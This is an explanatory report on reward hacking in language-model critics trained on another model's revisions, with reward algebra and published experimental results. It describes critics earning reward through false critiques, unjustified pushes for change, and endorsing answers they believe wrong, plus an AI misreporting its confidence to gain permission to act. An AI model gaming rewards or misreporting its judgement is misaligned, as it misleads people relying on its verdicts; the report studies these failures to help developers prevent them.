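# Reward hacking when a critic model is trained on another model's revisions

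## Training a critic on another model's revisions

A critic model is a language model that comments on the work of another model, the actor. The actor writes a first answer, the critic critiques it, and the actor uses the critique to revise the answer. Developers train critics to catch mistakes in code and mathematics, to improve long pieces of writing, and to help people supervise work that they could not easily check alone. Since it is hard to tell which critiques are good, many developers use a revision-based reward, which depends on the actor's revised answer rather than on the critique itself. This approach has produced some capable critics, but a critic can also earn reward without finding a real fault.

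### One episode of training

A small arithmetic problem illustrates the loop. A tray holds six rows of eight eggs, and five of the eggs are broken. How many are whole? The right answer is 43. Suppose the actor multiplies six by eight, gets 46, subtracts five and answers 41. The critic receives the question and this answer, and writes that the multiplication is wrong and the actor should redo it before subtracting. The actor then receives the question, its first answer and the critique, computes 48 minus 5, and answers 43. A short program compares 43 with the answer key and returns a reward of 1. It would have returned 0 if the actor had stayed at 41.

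Here the critic pushed, meaning it labeled the answer incorrect and requested a change. Its other basic move is to endorse, meaning it labels the answer correct and requests no change.

The critic learns by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs with a reward function and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, the actor revises the answer using each one, and training reinforces the critiques whose revisions score above the group's average. Training usually updates only the critic and leaves the actor unchanged.

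No step in this procedure checks whether the critique is correct. Suppose the critic had falsely written that the actor forgot to add the broken eggs back in. The actor, going over its work again, might still notice the slip in the multiplication, ignore the advice and answer 43. The reward would again be 1, and training would make the false critique more likely, just as it would the true one.

The correctness of the revision is a measurable proxy for what developers want, which is a true and useful critique. Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour that does not serve, or even harms, what the developers meant it to measure. The model does not have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour happened to score well.

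In reinforcement learning, "critic" can also mean a function that predicts future reward from a half-finished output and produces only numbers, without written comments. This older meaning is still current in works such as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

### Why developers reward the revision

Early language-model critics learned from people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries. Labelers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. On deliberately misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. Human labelers also directly marked whether individual critiques were valid and helpful.

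Such labels are expensive and less reliable than they seem. Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check other labelers' critiques, and they accepted only 73% of the unaided ones as valid. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, cite both the high cost and the uncertain quality of human annotation as reasons to do without it. An answer key cannot replace the labelers either, because the egg problem has one right answer but many acceptable critiques, which might name the faulty step or just ask for a recount.

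A revision is often much easier to test than a critique. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used revision of computer code as a "proxy task" for the critic, because critiques are difficult to evaluate directly but unit tests can show whether the revised program works. The tests run automatically, as many times as training requires.

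Another reason to train a critic on an actor's revisions is that a critique that reads well may be of little use to that actor. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) kept the first answer and the actor fixed on a set of writing tasks and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. A judge model, which scores text where no other check exists, rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions improved little more on average. When they instead kept the critique fixed and used a larger actor, the revisions improved substantially. Grading the critiques alone would not have revealed this. The experiment also points to a weakness in training on revisions, since a good revision may owe more to the actor than to the critic.

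The first critics trained on revisions appeared in 2023. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) paired a small critic with GPT-3, a frozen actor more than 200 times its size, and rewarded the critic for how closely GPT-3's revised output matched a reference answer. On one task, sorting words alphabetically, GPT-3 initially sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. Critiques from a critic that had only imitated example critiques lowered this to 38.9%, and reinforcement learning on the revisions raised it to 66.1%. However, the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." reached 65.9% without a critic. The trained critic had a clearer lead over that instruction on a planning task. Akyürek and colleagues judged the critiques only by the final results, and noted that nothing in their method prevents a critic's language from drifting from ordinary English, although they saw little sign of it.

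Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, applied the idea to agents that attempt a task several times. Their critic reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a reflection, which goes into the frozen actor's prompt for the next try. The critic's reward is the score of the new attempt minus the score of the old one. They reasoned that a frozen actor with little randomness in its sampling would change its behaviour mostly because of the reflection. This limits the effect of luck on the reward, but the reward still doesn't distinguish a sound reflection from any other text that happens to improve the actor's next attempt.

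By 2025 this had become a standard way to train critics. Xie and colleagues used it for code, and others used it for mathematics and general writing. *ProCrit* (2026), a paper on detecting sarcasm in image-text pairs, bases part of its critic's reward on a frozen model's revisions.

### Two ways in which ground truth is missing

Ground truth here means a check that does not depend on any model's judgment, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Critic training can lack it in two different places.

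In mathematics and code, an answer key or a test suite usually decides whether the revised answer is right, so a critic cannot earn reward by making a wrong answer look convincing. The critique itself goes unchecked, as with the imaginary advice about adding back the broken eggs.

Developers can narrow this gap somewhat. If the answer key shows whether the first answer was right, it also shows whether the critic was right to endorse it or push for a change. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards its critic for a correct verdict as well as for successful revisions, and *ProCrit* uses a similar combination. Rewarding the verdict still doesn't check the reasoning behind it. Tang and colleagues found that critics they had fine-tuned on examples with correct verdicts often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning.

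Stories, summaries and long research reports generally have no answer key, so developers use a judge model to score revisions. Yu and colleagues, for example, had a large language model compare each revision with the original answer and rewarded the critic according to how often the revision won. Nothing checks the critique itself, and the revision's score comes from the judge rather than from any ground truth. The critic therefore gets the same reward for a revision that the judge wrongly prefers as for one that is better.

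Which situation a developer is in depends on how they compute the reward, not on the kind of task. Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics, code, dialogue and summaries, and used the judge model's preferences as the reward for all of them, although answer keys and tests exist for mathematics and code problems. The situation also affects what a remedy can do. In mathematics, checking the critique against an answer key can expose a wrong verdict, but for an essay, any automatic check on the critique is likely to be another model's opinion.

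### Judging an answer and helping to repair it

A critic needs two abilities that are easy to run together. Judgement accuracy is how often the critic is right about whether the original answer was correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call this discriminability. Helpfulness is how far the critique helps the actor produce a better revision. (For Saunders and colleagues the same word had meant that a critique was valid in a human's eyes. The change of meaning follows the change in what developers reward.)

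A critic can judge answers accurately but do little to help the actor improve them. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 filtered critiques and tested it on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The trained critic judged answers with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% when the actor critiqued its own work. But the actor's accuracy after revision was 15.0% with the trained critic and 14.5% with self-critique, compared with 14.4% with no critique. The trained critic often located an error but then offered only vague suggestions or restated the problem. The test may account for part of the contrast between judgement and revision. The actor was wrong about 86% of the time, so if the test answers had the same mix, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 86% on judgement without helping the actor revise.

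An actor's accuracy can also rise when its critic judges poorly. In one experiment by Xi and colleagues, a fine-tuned critic commented on a stronger reasoning model's answers to TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems in mathematics, science and finance. The critic judged only 24% of the answers correctly, worse than tossing a coin, but the actor's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. By the usual measure, this critic was helpful, but it may have endorsed almost every answer while the actor found its own mistakes on a second pass. A critic that called every answer right would have had a similar judgement accuracy, about 22%. In the same experiment, a critic with 51% judgement accuracy raised the actor's accuracy by only slightly more, which makes this explanation more plausible.

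### Four possible transitions

Comparing overall accuracy before and after revision hides how individual answers changed. Each answer makes one of four transitions between correct and incorrect, which *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) names. The paper studies the model that receives criticism and does not train a critic, but the same categories apply. The table uses them for the paper's test of Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, on biomedical questions. The published percentages correspond to 172 questions.

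| First answer | Revised answer | Name given by Xu and colleagues | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Robustness | 76 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Correction | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | 76 |

The model had 88 right answers before the feedback and 84 after it. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that the feedback did almost nothing, when in fact it coincided with 20 changes in correctness, more of them harmful than useful. (With numbers this small, the net loss of four questions could easily be noise.)

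Two rates summarise the transitions. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that become right when the critic pushes:

fix rate = (wrong to right) ÷ (wrong to right + wrong to wrong)

The damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong when the critic pushes:

damage rate = (right to wrong) ÷ (right to wrong + right to right)

For the questions in the table, these rates are 8 out of 84 (9.5%) and 12 out of 88 (13.6%). Both are approximations because they should cover only the answers that a critic challenged, but Xu and colleagues mixed hostile, neutral and supportive feedback.

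The denominators matter because published figures often use a different one. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues say that Qwen3-max lost 6.98% of its initially correct answers, but their results add up only if the figure is 6.98% of all questions, which is about twice that share of the initially correct answers. Xie and colleagues report that their trained critic spoiled 0.85% of all solutions on one set of hard programming problems. Only 7.88% of the solutions were correct at the start, so the critic spoiled about one in nine of the correct ones.

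Training can also increase both corrections and new errors. Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a reward that depended only on whether its final answer was correct. Averaged over three science benchmarks, the share of questions whose answers changed from wrong to right rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, and the share that changed from right to wrong rose from 2.68% to 3.72%. Both kinds of change became about 40% more common, while accuracy after feedback fell from 45.4% to 45.0%.

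## Working out what a reward pays the critic to do

Whether a critic earns more by endorsing an answer or by pushing for a change depends on how the reward values the four transitions between right and wrong. Xi and colleagues tried three sets of values, all of which rely on an answer key. Let R₀ be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R₁ be the same for the revised answer. The three rewards are then:

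- final-answer reward = R₁
- difference reward = R₁ − R₀
- correction reward = 1.0 if R₀ = 0 and R₁ = 1; 0.2 if R₀ = 1 and R₁ = 1; 0 if R₁ = 0

| Transition | Final-answer reward | Difference reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A short calculation shows that the difference reward is not the strictest of the rewards, even though it is the only one that explicitly penalizes turning a right answer wrong. It also shows that the correction reward is not a sensible compromise, although it mostly rewards fixing wrong answers and gives a little for leaving right ones alone.

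### The break-even point

The derivation here is this report's own, not Xi and colleagues'. Let q be the critic's probability that the original answer is right, f the fix rate and d the damage rate. Assume that the actor leaves an endorsed answer unchanged and that f and d are the same for every push.

Under the final-answer reward, a critic that endorses gets paid exactly when the original answer was right. If it pushes, a right answer survives with probability 1 − d, and the actor repairs a wrong one with probability f. The expected rewards are:

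- endorse: q
- push: q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

Pushing pays better when the expected repairs, (1 − q)f, exceed the expected damage, qd. Rearranged, that condition is:

q < f/(f + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Below it, the critic gets more reward by pushing, and above it, by endorsing. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to d. If the actor is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, it is two thirds, whether the rates are 20% and 10% or 2% and 1%.

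The difference reward subtracts the original answer's correctness, which averages q, from both expected rewards. The expected reward is then 0 for endorsing and (1 − q)f − qd for pushing. The break-even point is the same as before because the actor writes the original answer before the critique, so the critique cannot change whether that answer was correct.

Under the correction reward, endorsing earns 0.2q and pushing earns 0.2q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f. Pushing therefore pays better when:

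q < f/(f + 0.2d)

The damage rate now has a fifth of its previous weight in the critic's reward. By spoiling a right answer, the critic forgoes only the 0.2 it would have received for leaving the answer alone, while it still receives the full 1.0 for a repair.

Doctors face the same kind of choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule that doctors should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing the disease with a wrong answer, B with f and H with d gives the break-even point for the final-answer reward. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh harm more or less heavily than benefit. The correction reward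 similarly gives harm a weight of 0.2.

The same algebra covers any reward that assigns fixed values to the four transitions. The break-even point is f/(f + wd), where w is the reward gap between a preserved right answer and a spoiled one, divided by the gap between a repair and a persistent error. The value of w is 1 for the final-answer and difference rewards and 0.2 for the correction reward.

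Xu and colleagues set the reward at 1.0 for wrong to right, 0.6 for right to right, −1.0 for right to wrong and −0.1 for wrong to wrong. They used this reward to train the model that receives criticism. If a developer gave a critic the same reward, w would be 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45, and the critic would need a better reason to push for a change than under the final-answer reward. Xu and colleagues kept the penalty for persistent errors small so that the model would not learn to revise blindly. The formula supports that choice, because a penalty of 1.0 would have lowered w to 0.8.

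### Why the difference reward trains the same critic

The final-answer and difference rewards share a break-even point, and with GRPO they also train the critic the same way whenever every critique in a group comments on the same answer, as in the training by Xie and colleagues. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one right answer, and the actor keeps the answer after three of them and changes it to a wrong one after the fourth. The final-answer rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The difference rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with an average of −0.25. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which gives +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75 in both cases, so the −1 penalizes the critic no more than the 0 does.

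Outside GRPO, the equivalence holds on average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard argument. A policy-gradient method multiplies each output's reward by the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make that output more likely. Averaged over the model's possible outputs, these directions cancel because the outputs' probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting from the reward a quantity that does not depend on the sampled output therefore does not change the expected update.

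Han and Hu also describe an exception. In many training systems, the model that writes the outputs differs slightly from the one being updated, so developers reweight the outputs and then clip or truncate extreme weights. After clipping, the directions no longer cancel exactly, so adding a constant to the reward can change the update. Subtracting the group's average reward first removes any such constant, so the exception matters mainly to developers who train on raw rewards.

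In the training runs by Xi and colleagues, which the next section covers, critics became too cautious under the final-answer and difference rewards and too aggressive under the correction reward.

### A reward for needless pushing

With a fix rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.1, the break-even point is 0.67 under the final-answer and difference rewards, and 0.91 under the correction reward. Between those two values, the correction reward rewards the critic for challenging answers that are better left alone.

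Suppose the critic reviews 1,000 answers and accurately gives each an 85% chance of being right, so 850 are right and 150 are wrong. If it endorses them all, 850 remain right. If it challenges them all, the actor corrects 30 wrong answers but makes 85 right ones wrong, which leaves 795 right.

| Critic's move at q = 0.85 | Accuracy after revision | Final-answer reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
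| Endorse | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.170 |
| Push | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.183 |

Under the correction reward, the critic gets 30 points for the 30 repairs and 0.2 points for each of the 765 right answers that stay right, or 153 points. The total is 183, about 8% more than the 170 points it would get for endorsing every answer. To get the higher reward, the critic has to call 1,000 answers incorrect when it expects 850 of them to be right, and it makes the actor's answers worse.

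The final-answer reward does not encourage this, but it can still encourage a critic to call an answer wrong when it thinks the answer is probably right. With the same rates and q = 0.6, endorsing earns 0.60 and pushing earns 0.62. Pushing helps here because the actor keeps most of its right answers and repairs some of its wrong ones, but the label "incorrect" is still unjustified. The better the actor is at keeping right answers, the more of these unjustified labels the reward will encourage.

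### A reward for approving answers that are probably wrong

Now suppose the actor rarely repairs an answer (f = 0.02), while d stays at 0.1. The break-even point under the final-answer reward falls to 0.17. A critic that gives an answer a 20% chance of being right is above that point, so it gets more reward on average by endorsing the answer.

Out of 1,000 such answers, 200 are right. If the critic pushes on all of them, the actor fixes 16 of the 800 wrong answers and spoils 20 of the 200 right ones, so accuracy drops from 0.200 to 0.196. The final-answer reward measures only how many answers are right at the end, so endorsing these answers earns a higher reward than pushing on them.

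Even so, the critic has called 1,000 answers correct after it estimated that 800 of them were wrong. Its judgement accuracy is 20%, and would have been 80% if it had called them all wrong. The reward therefore favours losing 60 points of judgement accuracy to gain 0.4 points of final accuracy. This matters little if only the actor reads the verdicts. But a person who uses them to decide whether to trust an answer will be badly misled, and developers often train critics to help people make that decision.

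The label "correct" both describes the answer and serves as an instruction to the actor to leave it alone. A doctor can say that a patient is probably ill and still advise against treatment. A critic that can only endorse an answer or push the actor to change it cannot separate its assessment from its advice, and the final-answer reward scores only the advice.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses this conflict for an expert who gains from the decision their forecast triggers. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback, which gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Paying only for accuracy does not generally remove this incentive. Boutilier proposes a compensation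 rule, an extra payment that combines with the expert's private gain to reward an honest forecast.

A bonus for a correct verdict works in a similar way. If the critic receives a bonus b for each correct verdict in addition to the final-answer reward, the break-even point is (f + b)/(f + d + 2b), which moves towards one half as b grows. With f = 0.02 and d = 0.1, a bonus of 0.007 is enough to make pushing the better move at q = 0.2, because without the bonus the critic loses very little reward by pushing. The bonus has to be larger when q is closer to one half, and at q = 0.4 it must exceed 0.14.

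In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) apply Boutilier's model to the oversight of AI systems. In their version, an AI reports its confidence that an action will succeed. It is rewarded for accuracy, but the same report determines whether it gets permission to act, which it also values. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the approval rule that serves the overseer best also gives the AI a reason to misreport, unless permission is worth so much that every AI would lose little by exaggerating. However, the distortion is predictable, so an overseer who knows how much the AI values permission can raise the required confidence to compensate and approve exactly the cases it would have approved if all reports were honest.

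By analogy, someone who knew f and d could decode the verdicts of a critic trained on the final-answer reward. In the example above, "correct" would mean only that the critic puts the chance at 17% or more. This decoding recovers very little, because the critic gives the same verdict at 20% as at 95%, and those are the cases a reader most needs to tell apart.

### Break-even points for real models

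The examples use round numbers, but measured rates cover a similar range. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers and counted the four transitions. No critic took part, so these rates describe how an actor responds to a general instruction to check its work. The rates for an actor with a critic are rough conversions of figures that Xie and colleagues report as shares of all problems. In the table, GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, BoolQ yes-or-no questions about a passage, CodeContests hard competitive programming problems, and MBPP+ basic programming problems. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

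| Actor and source of feedback | Task | Initially right | Fix rate | Damage rate | f/(f + d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to recheck | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to recheck | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, told to recheck | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained critic | CodeContests | 7.9% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 0.10 |
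| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained critic | CodeContests | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained critic | MBPP+ | 77.8% | 11.0% | 1.8% | 0.86 |

The programming rates include solutions that the critic endorsed, so they understate the fix and damage rates after a push. A critic with any skill challenges a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the right ones, so the table understates the damage rate by more than the fix rate. The true break-even points for the programming tasks are therefore probably lower than those shown.

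The low fix rate in the silence example is therefore realistic for hard problems. The contrast between the two programming sets is more awkward for a developer. With the same actor and the same trained critic, the final-answer reward favours endorsing a CodeContests solution that has a 40% chance of being right, and challenging an MBPP+ solution that has an 80% chance. A critic that followed these incentives would be lenient on hard problems and suspicious on easy ones, which is close to the opposite of what a person checking the code would want. (On CodeContests, a well-informed critic would still push most of the time, because about 92% of the first solutions were wrong.)

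A critic that challenges every answer raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below the break-even point, at which it damages as many answers as it fixes. Zhang derives an equivalent identity, in which the net change in accuracy equals the fix rate times the share of answers that were initially wrong, minus the damage rate times the share that were initially right. Llama-3.1-8B started far below its break-even point and gained 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B fixed wrong answers at the same rate and damaged right ones much less often, but it started slightly above its break-even point and lost 1.1 points. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models Zhang tested on BoolQ and for 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K.

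### Pushing round after round

Many systems repeat the critique and revision several times. Xie and colleagues describe this as a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state, here whether the current answer is right. Their probability of a wrong answer becoming right corresponds to f, and their probability of a right answer staying right corresponds to 1 − d.

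If the critic pushes in every round, and a is the share of answers that are right before a round, the share afterwards is:

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs, (1 − a)f, equal the damage, ad, which happens at a = f/(f + d). This is the same expression as the break-even point because in both cases a push is expected to repair as much as it spoils, whether for a single uncertain answer or a whole set. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this level by 1 − f − d.

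With f = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the limit is 67% accuracy, and each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to it. Answers that start at 85% accuracy fall to 79.5%, 75.7% and 73.0% over three rounds, while answers that start at 50% rise to 55.0%, 58.5% and 61.0%. After enough rounds of criticism, both end up at about 67%, regardless of the quality of the first answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit for models that revise their own answers. They estimated the two probabilities from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at the same level. They did not test revision with an outside critic,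 and they caution that real self-correction can be much more complex than the theory.

The limit shows how much harm the correction reward could do over several rounds. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would assign every answer the actor's current accuracy as its q. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 85%, this critic would maximise the final-answer reward by endorsing everything, and accuracy would stay at 85%. If a developer applied the correction reward to each round separately, the critic would do best by pushing whenever accuracy was below 91%. It would therefore keep pushing as accuracy fell to 67%, because each push would increase its expected reward for that round.

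Xie and colleagues ran simulations with two invented sets of probabilities. Their "weak" critic has f = 0.15 and d = 0.3, and their "strong" one has f = 0.3 and d = 0.1. Constant pushing would lead to accuracies of 33% and 75%. From their starting accuracy of 10%, even the weak critic is worth having, since it has so few right answers to spoil. (Their simulation also selected the most promising of all the attempts, so its success rates need not settle at these limits.)

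Their real system stops revising as soon as the critic judges a solution correct, so a good critic can protect right answers and raise accuracy above the limit for endless revision. With a poor critic, repeated revision still turns right answers into wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 77.8% of the problems on MBPP+. Five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic reduced that to 74.6%, while five rounds with the trained critic raised it to 78.7%, about the same as after one round.

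The chain also assumes that the rates stay the same between rounds. Yang and colleagues made this more plausible by showing the model only its latest answer. Systems that keep earlier attempts in view may behave differently. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, gradually declined over repeated refinement, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved it. The paper attributes the decline to wrong drafts biasing later attempts, which would make the fix rate depend on the whole history of the answer. The decline alone doesn't show this, because accuracy would also fall under the Markov chain if it started above the chain's limit.

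### What the calculation leaves out

The largest simplification is that every push has the same effect. A critique that names the faulty step should lead to more repairs and less damage than one that says only "check this again". In the silence example, with q = 0.2 and d = 0.1, pushing becomes the better move once the fix rate exceeds 0.025, just above the assumed 0.02. Better critiques can therefore remove the incentive to stay silent, and the final-answer reward encourages the critic to write them. But the critic may settle into endorsing answers before it learns to write them. Once it rarely pushes, training has few critiques from which to reinforce the useful ones.

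The rates also vary from answer to answer. A problem that makes the critic unsure may well make the actor unsure too, so d could be highest when q is near the break-even point. Some actors also repair and spoil answers that the critic endorses. For them, f and d in the formula should be the amounts by which pushing raises those two rates. The calculation also assumes that an answer key scores the revision, and the break-even point moves if a judge model scores it instead.

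Finally, the critic partly controls f and d through its wording. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers to BoolQ questions, some encouraging the model to keep its answer and others encouraging it to switch. The more forceful instructions to switch added more spoiled answers than repaired ones. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. A critic can therefore change the reward for a push by making the same objection more or less insistent, without finding any new error.

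## Comparing three revision-based rewards by experiment

Xi and colleagues trained a critic with each of the three rewards and tracked how its behaviour changed. No reward made the critic better at recognising both right answers and wrong ones. Xie and colleagues had much more success with the final-answer reward on programming problems, although their critic's verdicts seem to have shifted in a similar way.

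### Three critics for school arithmetic

Xi and colleagues compared the three rewards on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned an actor to solve the problems and to follow critiques faithfully when revising, and then froze it. To give the critic a starting point, they had a model of the same size write example critiques, kept those that led to correct revisions, and fine-tuned the critic on them. This filter, like a revision-based reward, can accept a false critique.

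They then applied reinforcement learning to this supervised critic, once with each reward. During training they measured the actor's accuracy after revision, how often right answers became wrong, and how often wrong answers became right. They also measured the critic's judgement accuracy separately as the share of initially right answers it endorsed and the share of initially wrong answers it challenged. If a critic only becomes more lenient, the first figure rises and the second falls without the critic learning anything about arithmetic.

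Under the final-answer and difference rewards, the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones as training went on, but it corrected hardly any more of its wrong answers. Xi and colleagues call these critics conservative because they encouraged the actor to keep its answers. Under the correction reward, the actor corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy after revision was disappointing with all three rewards. In each run, the critic got better at judging one class of answers, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

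Xi and colleagues support this only with training curves and report no test scores for these three critics, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

### What the break-even point explains

The calculation in the previous section predicts much of this. By that calculation, the final-answer and difference rewards should produce similar critics, and the correction reward should produce one that pushes harder for revisions. It also explains why judgement accuracy rose on one class of answers and fell on the other. This happens when a critic's threshold for endorsing an answer changes but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not improve.

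The calculation doesn't explain why the final-answer reward made the critic more cautious than it had been at the start. That depends on the supervised critic's behavior and on the actor's fix and damage rates after a push, which Xi and colleagues do not report for this experiment. The actor's close adherence to critiques may have contributed, because an actor that follows critiques faithfully also follows mistaken ones, which raises the damage rate and favors endorsing. If the actor had followed critiques less closely, the critic might have pushed more often. In the writing experiments by Kim and colleagues, larger actors followed identical critiques more closely than smaller ones.

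The calculation also doesn't explain why the critic failed to become a better judge, because all three rewards favour good judgement. Suppose the actor solves 660 of 1,000 problems, close to its real accuracy on GSM8K, and has a fix rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.1. If the critic endorses everything, 660 answers are right after revision, and if it challenges everything, 662 are. If it judged perfectly, it would challenge only the wrong answers, and 728 would be right. The final-answer reward therefore favours learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

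However, the reward gives the critic only a weak incentive to judge correctly. When the critic challenges a right answer, it loses reward only if the actor then makes the answer wrong, which happens one time in ten. When it endorses a wrong answer, it loses only a one-in-five chance that the actor would have corrected it, so most false verdicts don't reduce the reward. The incentive is even weaker under the correction reward, where challenging everything earns 187 points and perfect judgement would earn 200. Xi and colleagues offer a similar but more general explanation, that rewards computed from the actor's responses target helpfulness and not judgement. The model was capable of better judgement, since a 3B critic reached 82.8% judgement accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when they rewarded correct verdicts directly as part of a two-stage method.

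The calculation also assumes a constant fix rate, but training could have raised it by reinforcing better advice. The curves cannot show whether repairs stayed rare because the critic seldom pushed for revisions or because its advice was poor when it did.

### How much reinforcement learning added

Xi and colleagues also trained critics on three datasets together and tested them on each. As baselines, they re-ran two earlier methods that reward only the revision. They ran Retroformer with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, and Xie and colleagues' CTRL with GRPO. The table gives the results for 3B models, with the actor's accuracy first and the critic's judgement accuracy in brackets. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

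| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Supervised | 44.2 (66.5) | 69.1 (76.3) | 46.5 (62.0) |
| Revision reward, PPO | 44.5 (65.1) | 70.5 (77.6) | 51.2 (58.4) |
| Revision reward, GRPO | 46.1 (69.3) | 70.6 (76.7) | 53.5 (62.2) |

Before reinforcement learning, the supervised critic had raised accuracy on MATH by 7.3 points, though some of that gain may come merely from giving the actor a second attempt. Reinforcement learning with PPO added 0.3 points, or 15 of the 5,000 test problems, and GRPO added 1.9 points. The PPO critic's judgement accuracy was only two points above the 63.1% that a critic would score by calling every MATH answer wrong.

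The gains over the supervised critic were larger on AQuA, mainly because that critic had made the actor worse. The test has only 254 questions, and the actor answered nine more of them correctly with the better of the two revision-trained critics than with no critic.

Results with other models were similarly modest. For a Llama model of about the same size on GSM8K, revision rewards raised accuracy from 50.8% with the supervised critic to 52.1% and 52.2%, while judgement accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.9% and 66.0%. When 7B critics advised a 72B actor on MATH problems, accuracy rose from 79.1% with no critic to 79.2% and 79.4%. Judgement did improve for the 7B critic trained with GRPO, which correctly judged 83.4% of GSM8K answers, compared with 79.4% for its supervised starting point.

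These baselines suggest that revision rewards usually helped the actor a little but did not reliably improve the critic's judgement. Small differences between the baselines mean little, and Xi and colleagues report the best result from each training run. Another of their comparisons gives some idea of the noise. In the second stage of their own method, which keeps a reward for correct verdicts, they replaced the final-answer reward with the difference reward. The two should train the critic the same way on average, yet accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA. The correction reward gave results in the same range, so the choice among the three seems to matter much less once the critic is also rewarded for its verdicts.

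### A stronger result on programming problems

The original CTRL begins with more informative supervised training. Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, as both the critic and the frozen actor. They ran the actor's programs against unit tests and gave the results to a model as hints for writing critiques. If a program passed, the hint was to praise it briefly. If it failed completely, the hint was to recommend starting again. For a partial failure, the hint contained the input, the expected output and the actual output. They discarded critiques that mentioned the hint, and fine-tuned the critic on the rest without showing it the hints.

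Xie and colleagues then trained the critic with GRPO on 18,820 programming problems. The critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and a critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test. They had first tried PPO, but its predictions of the reward were unstable. They attribute this to how hard it is to work out which parts of a critique led to the result. The same problem may have worsened the PPO baseline's results in the mathematics experiments.

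In testing, the critic saw no test results. The published percentages for CodeContests, the set of hard competition problems, correspond to 825 attempts, of which 65 passed before any critique. After one round of critique and revision, the numbers were:

| Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Passing after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19 | 15 | 69 (8.36%) |
| Supervised only | 29 | 25 | 69 (8.36%) |
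| Supervised, then GRPO | 39 | 7 | 97 (11.76%) |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 17 | 88 (10.67%) |

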